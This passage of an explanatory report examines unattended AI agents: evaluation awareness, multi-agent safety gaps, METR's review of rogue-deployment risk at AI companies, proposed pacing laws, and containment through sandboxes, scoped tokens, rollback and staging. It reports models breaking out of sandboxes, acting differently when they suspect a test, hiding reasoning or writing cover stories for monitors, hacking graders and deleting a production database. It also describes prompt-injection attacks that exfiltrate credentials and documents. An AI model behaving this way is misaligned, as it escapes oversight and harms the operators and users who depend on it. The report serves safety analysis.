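Newer models do much better on some tests. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the AISI incident. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the release.

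This is a substantial improvement if it carries over to ordinary use. But Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. In a UK AISI test, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from the institute's own tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

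A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' behaviour changes, using tools that partly reveal their internal processing. On a ten-point scale, a score of six or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records in one set of audits reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The score doesn't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this.

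That missing estimate matters because a model that usually suspects a test may behave very differently when it believes it is doing real work, and the overall rate of misbehaviour would not show this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves in 3% of the runs in which it suspects nothing. If suspicion prevents all misbehaviour, the three bad runs in every hundred must come from the four without suspicion, which is a rate of 75%. These figures are only an illustration, since the real 3.1% and 96% come from different tests.

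According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations. Both explanations could be true. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, describes the worst case as a model that can deceive and can recognise tests, so it appears harmless during testing but behaves differently once a customer is using it.

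The AISI incident suggests that a model would not always behave well even if it always suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A model that mistakes a real customer for part of a test could therefore be more dangerous, especially if nobody is there to correct it.

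Models can also respond to being monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. That doesn't mean they behaved worse, but a shorter record gives a human or AI reviewer less to examine.

For an operator, this means tests are better at showing that an agent is unsafe to leave unsupervised than at showing that it is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model that damages a test database has shown that it can do so under at least some conditions, but one that leaves the database alone may be safe or may have recognised the test.

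Better tests could narrow the gap. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have deeper access to models, including their internal workings, which could help them tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien also calls for stronger safeguards after a model's release. Records of ordinary work would help too, because an agent moving a real customer database has less reason to suspect a test. But those records come from watching agents, so operators who want test results to replace watching would still have to do some of it.

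### Why agents in teams check less

Operators may hope that agents in a team will supervise each other when no person is present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team takes as much care as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

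The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Meeting the safety target required treating at least 27 sepsis patients, which would bring the average cost across the 100 test patients to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

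With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The difference was about 35 points for two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about five points or less for two weaker ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s. A bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when other people could do so. In the team, coders tended to stay within their own assignments. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

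In the loss formula, failing to run the program lengthens the detection delay, and leaving a known problem to someone else lengthens the response time. A team can therefore be slow to correct a fault even though nine agents are active all night.

Across all the models, the single agent's program scored 24 points higher on safety than the team's. The difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, although they did not assign those behaviours at random. They also used an AI model to identify the behaviours in the records, and it had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, but it may still have searched some records more closely than others.

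The problem arose because nobody on the team was assigned the whole program. The coders were not simply careless, since developers train agents to follow their assignments closely, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can cause other problems.

More discussion did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agents review one another's work, told reviewers to look for safety problems, and tried a group chat, which partly helped the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy made one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and had the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements alone did not make agents test more often, but they seem to have made individual coders more cautious.

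The results were less clear in a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap there was only three points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Teams with both the safety lead and the written requirements came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams were still eight points behind. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

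A firm that tests one agent and then leaves a team of them working overnight is relying on a result that may not apply to the team. The difference between one agent's results and a team's depends on the task as well as the model, so a small difference on one task doesn't guarantee a small one on the next.

Teams are also growing well beyond nine. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, and that 1,000 agents completed it in about eight days. One safety lead could hardly check the work of 999 other agents, so a team that size would need several. Someone would still have to be responsible for faults that arise only when the parts each lead checks are run together.

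## AI companies' own research agents

The engineer who had 1,000 agents build an operating system works for the company that makes the agents. AI companies use their own agents heavily, as the Codex hours of OpenAI's staff suggest, and much of the work goes into developing the next generation of models. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models for its work, can begin before public release, so research agents may run on stronger models than any customer can buy.

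These agents are very valuable to the companies that run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR then spent 11 weeks studying the effect on Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even at 1.4 times, a company would do a year's work in under nine months, which is a large gain to lose by making agents wait for people.

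Outside oversight is weak because most outsiders can't examine a model that the company hasn't released. Internal oversight may be better than at an ordinary firm, because an AI company employs many people who understand agents, and it can record everything the agents do. But those employees also benefit from the agents' speed, and the agents need access to the company's code, computing power and training data to do the work.

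That access creates risks that access to a customer database doesn't. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage, METR lists nine ways a misaligned model could prepare a later catastrophe. They include poisoning the training data of future models, hiding weaknesses in code to help those models, and deliberately doing poor safety research. Anthropic was assessing possibilities, not reporting events. Several of the nine would do harm only after the company had trained another model, so the problem could go undetected for months, and by then the new, faulty model might be doing research itself.

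### METR's test of four companies

The broadest outside study of internal deployment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

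METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without anyone's permission or knowledge. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. An agent would need those skills to keep a rogue deployment going once people started looking for it.

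As for motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. But an agent that didn't seek power might still start unauthorised copies of itself to finish its assigned work in time.

Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had gaps.

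METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This is more reassuring about response time than about detection delay. An investigation begins only when someone suspects a problem, and METR's conclusion doesn't rule out a small rogue deployment that nobody is looking for. The conclusion also applies only to the models of early 2026. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

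METR acknowledged the exercise's weaknesses. Any company could leave silently before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether others joined and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It was slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but METR still needs their goodwill to get access again.

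### What later reviews could reveal

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In the autumn it published narrower studies of Anthropic, including Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms differed considerably.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
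| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Non-public information about itself |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive non-public data from Anthropic | Non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

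The November work shows what an outsider can add. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

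In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Without access to the private data, outsiders would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement.

They still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since rivals would want to copy whatever speeds up research most, but it also makes the most valuable uses of research agents among the hardest for the public to examine.

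### Keeping the strongest models inside

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their most powerful internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios article, published in November, draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

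The sources are unnamed, and outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were without the test results. The sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. METR's confidence in monitoring had rested largely on people being able to read the models' reasoning. If the sources are right, METR's findings from the spring are a poor guide to how well the same safeguards would work now.

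OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic is right about internal models. Withholding a model keeps it from customers who might misuse it, but the company's own agents may have far more access than a customer's would. The break-in at Hugging Face involved unreleased models. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Keeping those models off the market would not have protected Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice its faults.

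### Outside evaluators

Risk assessments usually focus on one model at the time of its public release, by which point the company may already have used it for its own research. METR therefore wants regular outside assessments of the whole company, including its unreleased models and its monitoring. If these took place every six months, a model that went into use just after one assessment could still work for nearly six months before the next.

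Outside evaluators stationed inside a company could fill some of those gaps. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. As a precedent, bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

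Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

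*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

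Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about authority still holds. A bank supervisor represents a regulator that can restrict what the bank does, whereas METR can mainly publish. Publishing has some value because METR's reviews made Anthropic's private doubts about its acceleration public. Six people also can't follow everything a large company's agents do. They would be more useful checking whether the monitoring works and whether anyone responds to its alarms.

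### A wait before one model helps build the next

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined legislation that would give outside oversight legal force. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a company's internal training and deployment as well as its releases.

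Amodei also proposed a waiting period aimed directly at research agents. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve those of future models. An agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

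Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its older agents continue the research until 30 April, while staff and evaluators test the new model. If they find a serious fault, they find it before the new model has worked on its successor. But the wait doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Anthropic took at least six months, about twice the longest wait Amodei suggests, to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's systems.

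The rule would also be hard to define. A company might make a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a step to "significantly greater" capabilities. If the rule still allowed a new model to do safety research, some of the results could make future models more capable too. These distinctions will be harder to enforce if, as Kinniment and colleagues found, capabilities are getting harder to measure.

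Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and to secure the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model.

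Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how much time these measures would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue, though Lifland suspects this figure is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from a forecasting model, and those for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain.

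### How much delay is worth its cost

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until their safeguards are good enough. A cap would avoid some disputes over whether a particular model is safe.

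Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six such waits would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because the older models would keep working.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

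Amodei thinks a general pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would miss out on AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying AI-assisted medical research could lead to similar deaths in other families. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh those losses against the chance of a catastrophe.

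A company that chooses to delay can also lose ground to its competitors. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead waited 90 days alone, it could lose much of that lead. A rule that applied to every leading company would preserve their relative positions, which is one reason to make it law. Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

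David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but firms building small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of a company's revenue of $20 billion, but 40% of a revenue of $50 million.

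The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier AI, and a firm that adapts a small model to process invoices doesn't need a rule about building the next frontier model. The objection is stronger for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, because it would face the full burden of the law just as it began to compete with the incumbents. Exempting small models also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, leaving them with few guardrails.

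Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability may work where an agent harms an identifiable outsider, such as the owner of a computer system it breaks into. It works less well for internal research, because the company hasn't sold the agent to anyone, and a fault the agent introduces may do no visible harm until a later model is in use. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that liability alone would not give companies the right incentives. For losses larger than the company could pay, a rule has to take effect before the agent starts work.

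## Limits that hold when no one is present

An operator can also enforce a rule before an agent starts work by restricting what the agent is able to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) contrasts such limits with supervising what an agent does. It calls the damage a failure could do the "blast radius". Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

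In the loss formula, supervision mainly shortens the detection delay and the response time. Most limits instead reduce the immediate loss or the damage rate, so they still help when nobody checks on the system for ten hours.

### Isolated environments

Claude Code has a sandbox for the agent's commands. By default, sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval to reach a new internet address. Within these limits, the agent can work largely without interruption. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a tighter limit also gave the agent more autonomy. That figure does not measure whether the sandbox reduced accidents.

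In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in a prompt that told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could reliably prevent the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

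A sandbox can fail through the connections it has to allow. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers. Someone showed the company that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox let the documents through because the servers' address was on its approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own access token.

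Isolation can also make detection slower. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and a firm's security software can't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but they can't watch it live.

A sandbox makes an agent less useful because some tools stop working inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox, Docker is incompatible with it, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it even to an approved address. The migration agent would have this problem immediately. Its engineer could exempt the migration script, but the script would then run with the engineer's full access, and the agent could edit the script if it was in the project folder.

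The sandbox also covers only commands, while the agent's own file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs and recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. For the migration, a container that can reach only a copy of the database would be better than an exemption.

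### Narrow credentials and separate live systems

The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that allowed too much. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. That token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make clear which type to choose.

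According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent was working in a test environment, but its broad token let it reach the live one. The same command would have failed with a token limited to the test environment. Separating test and live systems limits the immediate loss to test data, but only if no credential works in both. Separation also requires the firm to maintain a second system, and work that succeeds on tidy test data may still fail on real records.

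A token's expiry time limits how long a mistake or theft can continue. Cowork gives its virtual machine a single-session token that can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. The migration agent's token could expire at 08:30, which leaves time for a late finish. If the run were still going at 08:30, the agent would lose access partway through a step, so the firm would need to be sure stopping there was safe.

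Some products let an agent use a credential without holding it. Cloudflare's sandboxes and Claude Code can route requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real credential on the way out. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but not from doing anything the credential permits, such as deleting a live database. In Claude Code, the user has to list each credential to protect, because by default sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys.

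### Backups the agent cannot alter

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had complained that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

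Before the incident, people who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs through its API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, and to backups. An accidental deletion therefore causes an outage instead of a permanent loss if someone restores the data within 48 hours. The delay covers a weeknight but not a whole weekend. A deletion at 21:00 on Friday would become final at 21:00 on Sunday, ten hours before the engineer returned.

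Restoring a whole database also discards any good work done since the last backup. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can return to a point between any two of an agent's steps. The system takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs, copying only what has changed to save time. It can't do this for a remote database, so it records how to reverse each change, for example by keeping a row's old values. To roll back, it applies those reversals, starting with the latest, and restores the local files to match.

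This protection adds little time. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and found that it added 1% to the running time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of software configuration tasks. Conventional full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 database tasks, the protection added 3%, which would be 18 minutes in a ten-hour migration.

Planarian assumes nobody else changes the same data during the run. If the migration agent worked on the live database and a customer corrected an address at 03:00, rolling back to midnight could erase the correction. Planarian also can't recall a sent email. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee recovery outside the local system and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

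Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback and that ways to undo external effects were even rarer.

### Caps on money, actions and time

A cap limits the total damage from a fault that continues all night. If an agent may change at most 200 records an hour, a fault that starts at 21:00 can affect no more than 2,000 by 07:00. The cap has to count effects rather than commands, because PocketOS lost its database to one command.

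Someone other than the agent has to enforce a limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, as they worked, how much of their budget they would still need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. The agents that were best at the tasks were not reliably the best at this (the correlation was about 0.35).

An agent that reaches its cap can also end the night with no usable work. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) points out that a spending limit prevents overspending but doesn't ensure that the money produces anything, so it adds a rule that the agent must leave a recoverable output. When a program stops an agent abruptly at its limit, the agent may also lose its plans and what it has learned about the task. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that an agent near its limit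 should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or ask for more resources. No one is there to answer a request at 04:00, so the migration agent would do better to save its progress after each table.

Limits in current products have gaps. Claude Code can run scheduled tasks on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's documentation describes hourly limits on how many runs can start. When too many events arrive from GitHub, the service drops the extra ones, so an agent meant to review every proposed change will miss some. A task stops when it reaches its owner's subscription limit, unless the organisation has turned on usage credits and so pays for the extra use.

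### Stopping in a safe state

When a check fails and nobody is there to decide what to do, the agent should stop where it can wait without causing further harm. Stopping with half the tables moved is safer in a copy of a database than in the live one, because customers still use the original. Isolation therefore makes automatic stops safer as well as limiting what the agent can reach.

Anthropic has added such a stop to its scheduled tasks. In July 2026, its documentation described runs with no approval prompts. By November, runs normally started with Claude Code's automatic reviewer on, and after repeated blocks the run stopped and waited for a person. This makes the response to problems the reviewer detects almost immediate, but a run that stops at 21:30 produces nothing more until morning. The stop also doesn't help with faults the reviewer misses.

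A limit can also keep an agent stopped until a person acts. If a scheduled task loses its connection to GitHub, it skips its runs until its owner reconnects, and after 72 hours it turns off until the owner turns it back on. Anthropic presents this as account maintenance, but an operator could use the same design as a safeguard. For example, an agent might start tonight's run only if someone has reviewed last night's. Useful work would then stop over a holiday, and an engineer in a hurry might mark the review as done without reading anything.

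The right response to a crash depends on what has already happened. Cordon, a research system for controlling agents' actions, cancels a task automatically if no command has run. If a command ran partway, Cordon leaves the task for a person. It doesn't resend a message that may have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

A run can end normally even if the agent didn't do the work. Anthropic's scheduled tasks carry no error label if the session ended without a reported failure, so an engineer who looks only at the list of runs at 07:00 could overlook a migration that never finished.

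### Holding irreversible actions until morning

With staging, an agent prepares an irreversible action and a person releases it later. If the action is wrong, it does no harm before release. Staging delays the action and takes up the reviewer's time.

Programmers already work this way when they propose a code change and wait for a colleague to accept it. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a list at 02:00 every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft proposal. It works in a fresh copy of the code and normally puts its changes on a separate branch.

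Two defaults weaken this arrangement. The agent acts under its owner's GitHub identity, so it can bypass the rules that protect the main version of the code if the owner can. Each new task also lets the agent write to every service the owner has connected, unless the owner removes the ones the task doesn't need. An agent that holds its code for review could still send a message to the whole company at 02:00.

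Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, avoids the identity problem by giving the agents a separate account that can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. The agents start work on his eight software projects five times a day, including at 01:05. In one run in November they opened 36 proposals, and he merged 33 within a few hours. If he spent three hours reviewing all 36, each got five minutes on average. That run is good evidence that staging can preserve a lot of useful work, although it comes from one developer and a merged change may still contain errors.

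*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to other kinds of action. Cordon makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it examines the task as a whole, because a series of steps can do harm even if each step looks reasonable. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise it and post the summary to a group chat.

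Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky tasks in the test, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time. It also discarded a cleanup command's deletions when they exceeded the policy's cap, even though the command stayed within a permitted folder. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon is built to detect, so it would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary use. When all approvals were granted, tasks took 23% longer on average, or about six seconds. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it, or control a tool whose effects it can't see.

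The operator also has to decide which actions to hold. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether the system can reverse their effects fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't reverse at all. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the reversible share of a task depends on the agent's tools, so the operator can know it before the run begins. In the migration, 99% of the task is reversible, but the other 1% includes deleting the old database.

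### The migration with limits in place

Suppose the firm repeats the overnight migration with these protections. The agent works in a copy of the database, with a token that doesn't work on the original and backups that it can't change. It carries out 990 actions and prepares the other ten for the engineer to review. Snapshots add 3% to the running time, so it finishes the 990 at about 07:12. The engineer starts reading at 07:00 and spends five minutes on each of the ten. The agent then needs six minutes to carry them out, so the migration ends at about 07:56 instead of 07:00.

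If the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, leaving the agent alone saves $1,000 compared with watching it all night. The morning review costs $83, which leaves 92% of the saving. The old database can stay for another week if there is some storage to hold it, and customers will hardly mind getting the email about the login page at 08:00.

Earlier, a fault in the unprotected run cost $7,500 on average. A fault in the copy harms nobody until the engineer releases the result. Suppose the engineer catches 80% of faults and throws the copy away each time, which wastes a night worth $1,000. The other 20% are released and cost $7,500 on average, so the average loss from a fault is $2,300. The table assumes, again with invented figures, that one night in ten has a fault.

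| Version of the night | Saved on supervision | Expected loss from faults | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended, no limits | $1,000 | $750 | $250 |
| Work in a copy, ten actions wait | $917 | $230 | $687 |
| The same, with two hours of extra setup | $717 | $230 | $487 |

With no extra setup, the protected version is better when more than about one night in 60 has a fault. Setup matters most for a job the firm does only once. The firm must also bring across any changes customers made overnight, which takes longer if the service stayed open.

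This result depends on leaving all the emails and deletions until the end. If an irreversible action came up at 23:00 and the rest of the work had to wait for it, the agent would complete only a fifth of the migration before morning.

Sometimes the valuable step is irreversible and can't wait. Suppose the agent is arranging computing capacity for the new database, and at 22:00 it finds a supplier's offer that would save the firm $5,000. The offer expires at 03:00, and the contract can't be cancelled. If the agent prepares the contract and waits until 07:00, the firm loses the offer and keeps perhaps an hour of preparation, worth $100, so staging removes 98% of the gain.

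The firm could instead authorise the agent in advance to spend up to $20,000 with suppliers on an approved list. If a bad contract would waste the full $20,000, this pays off on average only if the chance of a bad contract is below 20%. The cap limits the firm's loss to $20,000, which a large firm might accept and a small one might not. A spending cap is less useful when the urgent step involves no spending, such as warning 50,000 customers about a suspected fraud. Nobody can take back a mistaken warning, and an agent allowed to warn only ten customers would be of little use.

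### A joint budget for money, risk and attention

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes treating autonomy as something that an organisation spends. Each task uses money, risk and human attention, and the organisation should choose the plan *p* with the highest value of

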